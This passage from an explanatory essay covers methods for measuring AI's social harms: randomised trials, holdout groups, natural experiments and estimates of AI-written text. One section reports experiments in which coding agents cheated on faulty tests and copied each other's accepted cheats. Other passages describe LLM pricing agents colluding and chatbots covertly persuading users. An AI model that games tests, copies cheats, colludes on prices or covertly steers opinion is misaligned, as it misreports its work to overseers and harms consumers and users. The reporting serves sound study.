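Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would be without one. A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, shows why an unexposed group is useful. It gave 106 people with psychiatric symptoms access at once and made another 104 wait eight weeks (Psychiatric News, 2025). After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.13 points among those with access and by 2.63 points in the waiting group. Access therefore accounted for a difference of 3.5 points, but without the waiting group, an investigator might have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement.

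### What a one-point shift in opinion amounts to

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

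Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in everyday life.

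*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive in such conversations than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers attribute the advantage largely to how much information AI can supply quickly, since coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A covert persuader has to wait for the topic to arise and avoid detection, which may explain part of the gap between 1 point and 21 points.

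The covert effect is also hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them has a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, larger than the effect itself. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise. Without that adjustment, a trial would need about 13,600 people per group for 80% power to detect an effect of this size.

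A 1-point change could still affect a national result, but only if many chatbots pushed in the same direction, as they might if they shared a model with a political slant. In an electorate of 100 million, it would then mean a net change of a million answers if everyone used such a chatbot, or 300,000 if 30% did, which is enough to decide a close referendum. The chatbot in the trial argued against whatever its user believed, so in an evenly divided country the changes would largely cancel out.

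An unintended slant may have less effect than deliberate argument. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side changed people's views, but models without such instructions had no detectable effect. The paper compares its results with an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 points, though that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

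The effect over years depends on how much of each shift lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose covert persuasion adds 1 point every eight weeks. The cumulative effect would be much smaller if only 40% of each shift remained after a month than if nothing faded, whether or not the remaining 40% kept fading.

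| What happens to each 1-point shift | Cumulative effect |
|---|---|
| None of it fades | 1 × 6.5 = 6.5 points in the first year |
| It falls to 40% within a month and then stays there | 1 × 0.4 × 6.5 = 2.6 points in the first year |
| It keeps falling by 60% every month | Never more than 1/(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 1.2 points |

An eight-week trial can't distinguish between these. Measuring opinions again six months after the persuasion stopped would help, and would cost far less than continuing the trial for years.

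Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is good evidence against frequent shifts of 21 points, which would be hard to miss, but weak evidence against a shift of 1 point, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points.

### Agents that copy one another

The usual analysis of a trial assumes that treating one participant doesn't affect another. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Parikh and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from what one person does and then changes what it shows that person's friends, which turns personal exposure into ambient exposure for others.

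Agents that read one another's work can influence each other more directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass this test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed the automated check, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

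That comparison could partly reflect differences between the problems, since a problem that invites cheating makes an agent more likely both to see a cheat and to produce one. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record, which gives stronger evidence. Planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

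Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another problem, no agent copied the planted cheat.

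These results are good evidence that agents' actions are not always independent, although they don't show how often cheating spreads in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Outside an experiment, it is also hard to tell whether agents are copying each other or already shared an inclination to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used exploits suggested by others on a message board. Agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun.

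Interference, in which treated agents affect untreated ones, can make a trial understate an effect. Suppose a deployer gives a new instruction to half of the agents working on a shared codebase, and it raises their rate of cheating from 5% to 25%. If the other agents copy some of the cheats and their rate rises to 15%, the trial will show an increase of 10 points instead of 20. The deployer can avoid this by assigning whole teams to the old or new instruction and giving each team its own codebase. The trial's ability to detect an effect then depends more on the number of teams than on the number of agents.

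### Long-term holdout groups

Trials of a few weeks are too short to detect some harms. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that dependence on AI and the loss of skills build up over months of use, so tests before release can't find them. A company can run a much longer trial by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who get a new feature months or years after everyone else.

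*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured slowly learned responses to search advertising. People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, so a short trial can suggest that showing more advertisements increases revenue while missing the later loss of clicks. The researchers showed two random groups different advertisements for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from what they had learned earlier. The quality of past advertisements drove this learning, and Google halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results.

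The same method could measure whether an AI assistant weakens a skill. A company might give a writing assistant to one randomly chosen group of employees and withhold it from another for a year, then ask both groups to write a report without the assistant. Comparing the reports would separate a lasting change in ability from the help the assistant gives while people use it.

A holdout group works less well if its members can get the exposure elsewhere. If half of the employees without the assistant use a rival product with the same effect, the measured difference falls by half, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it.

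A holdout group may not reveal harms from ambient exposure, which affect people whether or not they use the AI themselves. Suppose an AI provider withholds its form-filling tool from a random tenth of residents, and use of the tool lengthens the queue for benefits. Residents without the tool wait in the same queue as everyone else, so the trial shows no difference in waiting times, even though random assignment has removed all confounding.

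Assigning whole districts can reveal the effect on waiting times if each district has its own benefits office. The provider might offer the tool to nobody in some districts, half of the residents in others and everyone in the rest. If waits then average six, eight and ten weeks, the districts' averages reveal a delay that a comparison between neighbours missed. Comparing the three groups also shows whether waits rise steadily with use or only after an office reaches its capacity.

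Districts are useful in this way only if the harm stays within them. Residents of every district borrow in the same financial markets and read the same websites, so withholding a tool from one district would not protect its residents from a market crash or a narrower range of public text.

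## Natural experiments: bans, outages and uneven adoption

Investigators can seldom withhold an AI system from whole districts or countries, but a ban, a server failure or an uneven launch may have the same effect. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes exposure for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Because it can change exposure for a whole market at once, it may also reveal harm from ambient exposure.

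### Comparing two changes

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group. If residents of one district get an AI form-filling tool in January and residents of a neighbouring district don't, the neighbouring district is the unexposed group.

| | Average wait before | Average wait after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
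| District with the tool | 6 weeks | 9 weeks | +3 weeks |
| District without the tool | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | +1 week |

Effect of the tool = (9 − 6) − (6 − 5) = 2 weeks

Comparing only the two later waits would give an effect of three weeks, but that includes a one-week gap that existed before the tool arrived. Comparing the first district only with its own past would also give three weeks, but that includes a one-week rise that happened in both districts.

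The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, waits in both districts would have changed by the same amount. This can't be observed directly, so investigators run a pre-trend check to see whether waits in the two districts moved together in earlier years. If waits in the first district had long been growing faster, the tool probably didn't cause all of the two weeks. Passing the check supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. For example, a factory closure in the first district that same January would also lengthen the queue, and the pre-trend check could not detect it.

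A placebo test is a kind of negative control. It repeats the same calculation where the tool can't have had an effect, for example using a date two years before the tool arrived.

Sometimes no single unexposed district resembles the exposed one closely enough. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unexposed districts, with weights chosen so that the average tracks the exposed district over many earlier months. For example, if the exposed district had a six-week wait, giving 60% of the weight to a district with a five-week wait and 40% to one with a 7.5-week wait would match it. If waits in those two districts later rise to six and nine weeks, the weighted average rises to 7.2 weeks. With a wait of nine weeks in the exposed district, the estimated effect is 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 weeks.

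### Petrol prices in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software learns from past prices, sales and costs, and most stations that buy it let it set prices without human intervention. Competition authorities worry that such software could learn tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects its rivals to match a price cut immediately.

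Stations in Germany must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so the researchers had excellent data on the outcome but none on exposure, because no register recorded which stations used the software. They inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list the four markers: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week with the largest difference between the station's behaviour before and after it. A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if its breaks in at least two markers came within four weeks of each other. About 20%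 of stations met this condition.

That share alone is weak evidence of adoption. If each station's four break dates fell at random over three years, about a quarter of stations would have two within four weeks of each other. The timing is more convincing, since most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available, judging by vendors' promotional material.

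Adopters might also have earned more without the software, for example because a capable manager is more likely both to buy it and to run a profitable station. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts but should affect its margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) only through adoption. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that headquarters supported the software, perhaps with a subsidy, regardless of the local manager's ability. The estimate would still be biased if headquarters changed its general pricing policy at the same time.

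With this correction, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without a local competitor had no increase, which counts against the idea that the software simply predicts demand better, since a monopolist would gain from that too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and then by almost 40% relative to markets where none had.

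An investigator who compared adopters with non-adopters in the same small town would have missed the effect, because margins increased only in towns where every station was an adopter.

In the working version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software. Stations in these markets had also become more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Both findings are consistent with software gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable, though the researchers had no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company.

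Few drivers would have noticed the increase. The working version's figures imply a normal margin of about 8.4 cents a litre in two-station markets, so a 40% increase adds about €1.70 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Each station probably also acted lawfully in buying the software. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries targets communication between firms, and a station can adopt pricing software on its own without communicating with anyone.

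Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had detailed information on which algorithm each Swedish station used and when, so did not need to infer adoption. The few stations that used AI between 2021 and 2023 changed prices far more often, but their margins were somewhat lower on average. With so few adopters, hardly any local market can have had AI at every station, so the German results give no reason to expect higher margins there.

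### Pricing agents built on language models

The year's delay in Germany would give a regulator some time to act, but newer systems may not take that long. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says that earlier learning algorithms often needed long training periods, a barrier that agents built on language models avoid. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in simulated markets with two or three sellers and found that such agents can keep prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided markets among themselves without communicating directly.

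In a simulation, unlike in a study of petrol stations, the researcher sets the costs and the demand, and so knows exactly what the competitive price would be. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that existing studies typically put identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and information. If those differences disrupt collusion, the risk of collusion depends heavily on how many competitors share a model, which is another reason to record which model each firm uses.

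### Uneven access to ChatGPT

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 did not reach everyone equally. In 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs used these differences to estimate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The true effect may be larger, since some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. A programmer who gets a quick answer from a chatbot may be better off, but nobody else can find that answer later.

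Italy's ban cut off access to ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban makes a good natural experiment because the regulator acted without warning and to protect privacy, not in response to any economic effect of ChatGPT.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) applied difference-in-differences to over 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Using synthetic controls, they also found that Italians turned to tools for getting around the ban. Developers may therefore have recovered because they learned to manage without ChatGPT or because they regained access to it. If they regained access,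 the comparison in later weeks is mostly between ChatGPT users in Italy and ChatGPT users elsewhere.

A year later, in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, the same two researchers reached a more complicated result using daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They found that the ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced developers' output, while experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks. Even with a clean and sudden ban, the conclusion depended on whose work the researchers measured and how.

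Outages are shorter than bans but happen repeatedly. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock market hours. For each stock, it compared every five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading volume among retail investors (members of the public trading for themselves) fell by 5.6% during outages. The part of price volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%, and the part specific to each firm fell by 12.1%. A placebo test on trading volume found no significant effect.

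He's explanation is that ChatGPT correlates investors' mistakes, so they no longer cancel out. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) give an explanation more favourable to AI. They also found that trading volume and price variance fell during outages, but they attribute this to a loss of well-informed trading, and they found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. Because a fall in volatility fits both explanations, He tested whether prices later reversed, as they would after an overreaction. Prices did reverse after retail selling when ChatGPT was available, but most of the differences from outage periods were only weakly significant. The estimate of market-wide volatility is also less certain than 1.56 million observations might suggest, because all stocks share the same market and there were only 21 outages.

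Neither kind of interruption reveals much about slow effects. Suppose a programmer finished 10 tasks a week before using AI, finishes 13 with it, and finishes 8 in a week when it is unavailable. The interruption shows only the drop from 13 to 8. Working out that AI has raised the programmer's output by three tasks overall, or that the programmer's unaided ability has fallen by two, requires the figure from before AI. A short outage can't recreate that starting point, because an afternoon without ChatGPT doesn't restore a skill that faded over a year.

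### Colonoscopy before and after AI

One study of doctors did have figures from before they began using AI. Endoscopists look inside the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was used, so doctors still performed many colonoscopies without it.

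*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

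This is only half of a difference-in-differences, because the study had no comparison centres without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. One such change occurred when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Centres without AI would have gone through the same suspension, so subtracting the change at those centres could have removed its effect.

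The study's other figures are also a reason for caution. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Either the loss of skill was greater than the help the AI gave, or something else had changed. The five women among the 19 endoscopists accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their detection rate dropped by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the men.

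Later evidence points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
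|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data make a loss of that size unlikely among these six doctors. The less experienced group is a weaker test because practice during the roughly two-year study could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which used cumulative sums to track detection in 4,712 patients, also found no decline in detection during procedures without AI.

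Together these studies are evidence against a large and rapid loss of skill among experienced endoscopists, but not against a slower one. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a fall in unaided detection would be harmful. Doctors may practise less at what the AI does reliably and focus on other parts of the examination instead. In that case patients suffer only when the AI is absent or wrong, so investigators would need to record how often that happens.

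### The closing window

Natural experiments become rarer as AI spreads. A mathematics forum would now be a poor comparison for Stack Overflow, because models have become good at mathematics. If every German petrol station had adopted pricing software in the same week, researchers could have compared margins only with those of earlier years, when oil prices and demand were different. The harm would continue, but there would be no unexposed group to compare against, as in Rose's population in which everyone smokes.

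Providers could preserve some comparisons by staggering a new system's release across regions in random order. Each region would serve as a comparison until it received the system. The gaps between releases would have to be longer than the time the harm takes to appear. Gaps of a few weeks, for example, would have missed the German price rise. But longer gaps would also delay any benefits for the regions that wait.

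When a tool is released to different regions at different times, only regions that don't yet have it give a valid comparison. Suppose one region gets a form-filling tool in January and another gets it in July. In the first region, waits grow by one week by July and by two more weeks by December, as the backlog builds. In the second, they grow by one week between July and December. An analyst who compared the second region with the first over those months would calculate an effect of 1 − 2 = −1 week and wrongly conclude that the tool shortens waits.

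A staggered release also needs baselines from before it starts. The Polish centres had them because they already recorded what each colonoscopy found. Germany had required petrol stations to report their prices since 2013, four years before AI pricing became common, because officials were concerned about high prices and tacit collusion, but it had no equivalent record of the stations' pricing software. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of this software, which would also show whether neighbouring stations use the same product.

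## Traces of AI in public text and ideas

Nobody keeps a register of which articles, web pages or research papers people wrote with the help of AI. But language models favour certain words, so investigators can estimate exposure from published text, even for years when nobody was monitoring it. Anyone who reads AI-assisted text has ambient exposure, even if they have never used a chatbot.

### Counting excess words

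During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll without relying on the causes listed on death certificates. They used earlier years to project the number of deaths, then subtracted that projection from the actual number. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to words in 15.1 million research abstracts. They used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project how many abstracts would contain it in 2024, leaving out 2023 because AI could already have affected it.

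Expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

Suppose a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 10.5% in 2022. If that trend continued, the word would appear in 11.5% of abstracts in 2024. If the actual share is 15%, the excess is 3.5 percentage points, so at least 3.5% of abstracts were processed by a language model, provided that nothing else made the word more popular. This is a minimum because some AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word, and others would have contained it anyway.

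In the real data, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. To get a higher minimum estimate of AI use, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The excess was 13.6 points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 points for a separate set of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights". They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

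Vocabulary also changes for other reasons. In the same analysis of earlier years, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 all produced excess words, but these were almost entirely about the subject matter. The excess words of 2024 were almost all stylistic, and two-thirds were verbs, which a new disease or research topic would not explain.

The true share was probably much higher than 13.5%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) bases its calculation on how often a word appears in human-written texts, in AI-assisted texts and in the whole collection.

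AI-assisted share = (observed − human) / (AI-assisted − human)

The share of AI-assisted texts that contain a given word is unknown, but it can't be more than 100%. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the sampled abstracts, compared with an expected 33%.

AI-assisted share ≥ (50% − 33%) / (100% − 33%) ≈ 25%

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025, counting a paper even if AI edited only one paragraph. They used a set of words large enough that almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, which brings the minimum estimate close to the true share. The simple excess would have given only 17%. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

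These estimates depend heavily on the projection of what people would have written without AI. If 98.9% of papers contain a marker word and the projection is 90%, the formula gives an AI-assisted share of 89%. But if the correct projection is 95%, because human authors have picked up some of the words themselves, the share falls to 78%. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes in human usage to be small and slow. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI to help them write.

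### Estimating a share without classifying documents

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimate the share of AI writing in a collection of text by treating the collection as a mixture of human and AI writing. They studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers, at AI conferences. They measured how often people use each adjective in reviews written before ChatGPT, and how often AI uses each one in reviews they had a language model write. From these frequencies, they calculated P(x), the probability of sentence x's adjectives if a person wrote it, and Q(x), the probability if AI did. The estimated AI share, α, is the value that makes the whole collection most probable, found by maximising the sum of log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)) over all sentences.

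log-likelihood(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

A simplified example shows why estimating the AI share of a collection can work when classifying single documents doesn't. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the collection's sentences, the AI share must be 10%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. But AI wrote only 55% of the sentences that contain the adjective, so labelling them all as AI would be wrong 45% of the time. It would also miss the 89% of AI sentences that don't contain the adjective. The estimate of the total is still accurate for a large collection because it requires only the average frequencies.

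On test collections with a known mix of human and AI text, Liang and colleagues' estimates of the AI share were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth, while the best detector they tried was off by up to 6.2 points. They estimated that AI had substantially modified 10.6% of review sentences at one large conference in 2024 and 16.9% at another in 2023. They found no significant increase in AI-modified text in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

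The main weakness of mixture methods is that researchers have to guess which model people used and what they asked it to do. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams applied these methods to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated AI shares of 18% and 35%.

Detectors have also improved since 2024. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the most capable language models can now tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. Even so, a count of flagged texts needs correcting for false positives, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts will flag 1% of a collection that contains no AI text.

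### How much of the web and the news

The correction uses the same equation as the marker words, with a detector's verdict in place of a word.

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this method to 5.1 million web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. They estimated the error rates of two detectors separately for different kinds of page, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when almost any page flagged as AI had to be a mistake. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two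 years.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used one of the same detectors on the same archive, but didn't correct for the detector's errors. It found strong signs of AI authorship on only about 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The focus on English can't explain why Pew's figure is lower, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. AI text that the detector missed probably explains part of the gap. For example, if a detector caught 40% of AI pages, wrongly flagged 1% of other pages, and flagged 10% of pages overall, the true share of AI pages would be about 23%.

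Both figures include old pages that are still online. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

The share of all pages that contain AI text can also differ from the share among pages people read. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, but on 11.6% in the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia and the *Financial Times*. If 90% of the pages people opened were in the highest-ranked group and 10% were in the lowest, about 13% of those pages would contain AI text.

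AI assistants may draw on the less central sites more than people do. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran a detector on the pages ChatGPT cited in answer to a set of questions. The detector classified 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Someone who checks an assistant's answer against its sources may therefore be comparing it with other AI-generated text.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. A detector flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, most often in small local papers. In a check of 200 flagged articles, 94% of publishers had not disclosed the use of AI.

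### Markers that stop working

"Delve" became famous as a sign of ChatGPT's style. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers and found that the word was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. *Opinion paper*, on generative AI and the measurement of science, gives two possible reasons for the fall: authors learned to delete the word, or newer models use it less. Its excess use fell while AI use was still rising, so an investigator who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that AI use was falling.

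Using many words helps, because 796 of the 14,484 words that Bekkerman and colleagues tested rose significantly after 2022 and only 71 rose and then dropped. But a word list that worked for 2024 models will gradually go out of date. The mixture method has the same problem, which investigators can address by generating samples from each new model.

Researchers can't easily renew the human samples that both methods use. If people adopt the vocabulary of the AI text they read, both methods will count some human writing as AI, and if people avoid it, both will miss some AI use. Measuring human usage again would require texts that people certainly wrote without AI, which are hard to find after 2022. Researchers could collect some by asking a panel of volunteers to write under supervision every year.

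### From presence to harm

Excess use of a word such as "crucial" is only evidence of exposure to AI, whereas excess deaths are themselves a harm. A scientist whose first language isn't English may use AI to express a sound finding more clearly. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 papers in health informatics and concluded that AI assistance isn't simply a marker of lower-quality work.

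The newspaper study comes closer to measuring harm. Articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as articles labelled human. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused, because small papers used AI more and may also have fewer editors to check facts. Comparing articles from the same paper before and after it adopted AI would remove much of that confounding.

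### Do models give everyone the same answer?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar two answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When the models wrote a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

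Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs were answers to different questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that two answers to the same question will always score fairly high because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of same-question pairs with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains after this fairer comparison.

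Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 models on 12 topics. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of answers about time, but time was one of the topics with the least varied answers. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, though this helps only if users or developers do it.

Neither study collected answers from people, so we don't know how many would also compare time to a river. If 80% would, the models have narrowed nothing, but widespread use could make a large difference if the figure is 20%. Surveying a few hundred people without access to AI would be a cheap way to find out.

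### Is science narrowing?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers that used AI methods. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, the study mapped papers as points, with similar papers close together, and compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers spread. The AI papers' range was 4.63% narrower. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

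Ambitious scientists may both try new tools and publish more, which could explain part of the individual advantage of using AI. The gap remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

AI papers probably cover a narrower range because AI methods need a lot of data, and Hao and colleagues found that these papers cluster in areas where data is plentiful. Papers that share any technique may also resemble one another more than papers in general do. Because AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, they could be tightly clustered without narrowing science as a whole. The evidence is mostly about older machine learning, because language models appeared so late in the period.

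Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers across the sciences differed in each year from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the difference barely changed. In computer science, papers had been growing more alike since well before ChatGPT. In the health and life sciences, a decline in variety sped up after 2022, as it would if AI were making papers more alike. But the decline largely disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 phrases from standard statements about licensing, data and authors' roles, which more and more journals now print.

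This is good evidence against a large, general narrowing by 2025, though comparing vocabulary may miss cases where scientists ask similar questions in different words. Research by AI agents could have a stronger effect. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that the agents' ideas covered 7.5% less ground than human papers in the same research areas, and that switching to another model added little variety. AI can also widen research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a study showing that after the arrival of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research grew faster on proteins whose structure had previously been unknown.

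### Models that learn from other models

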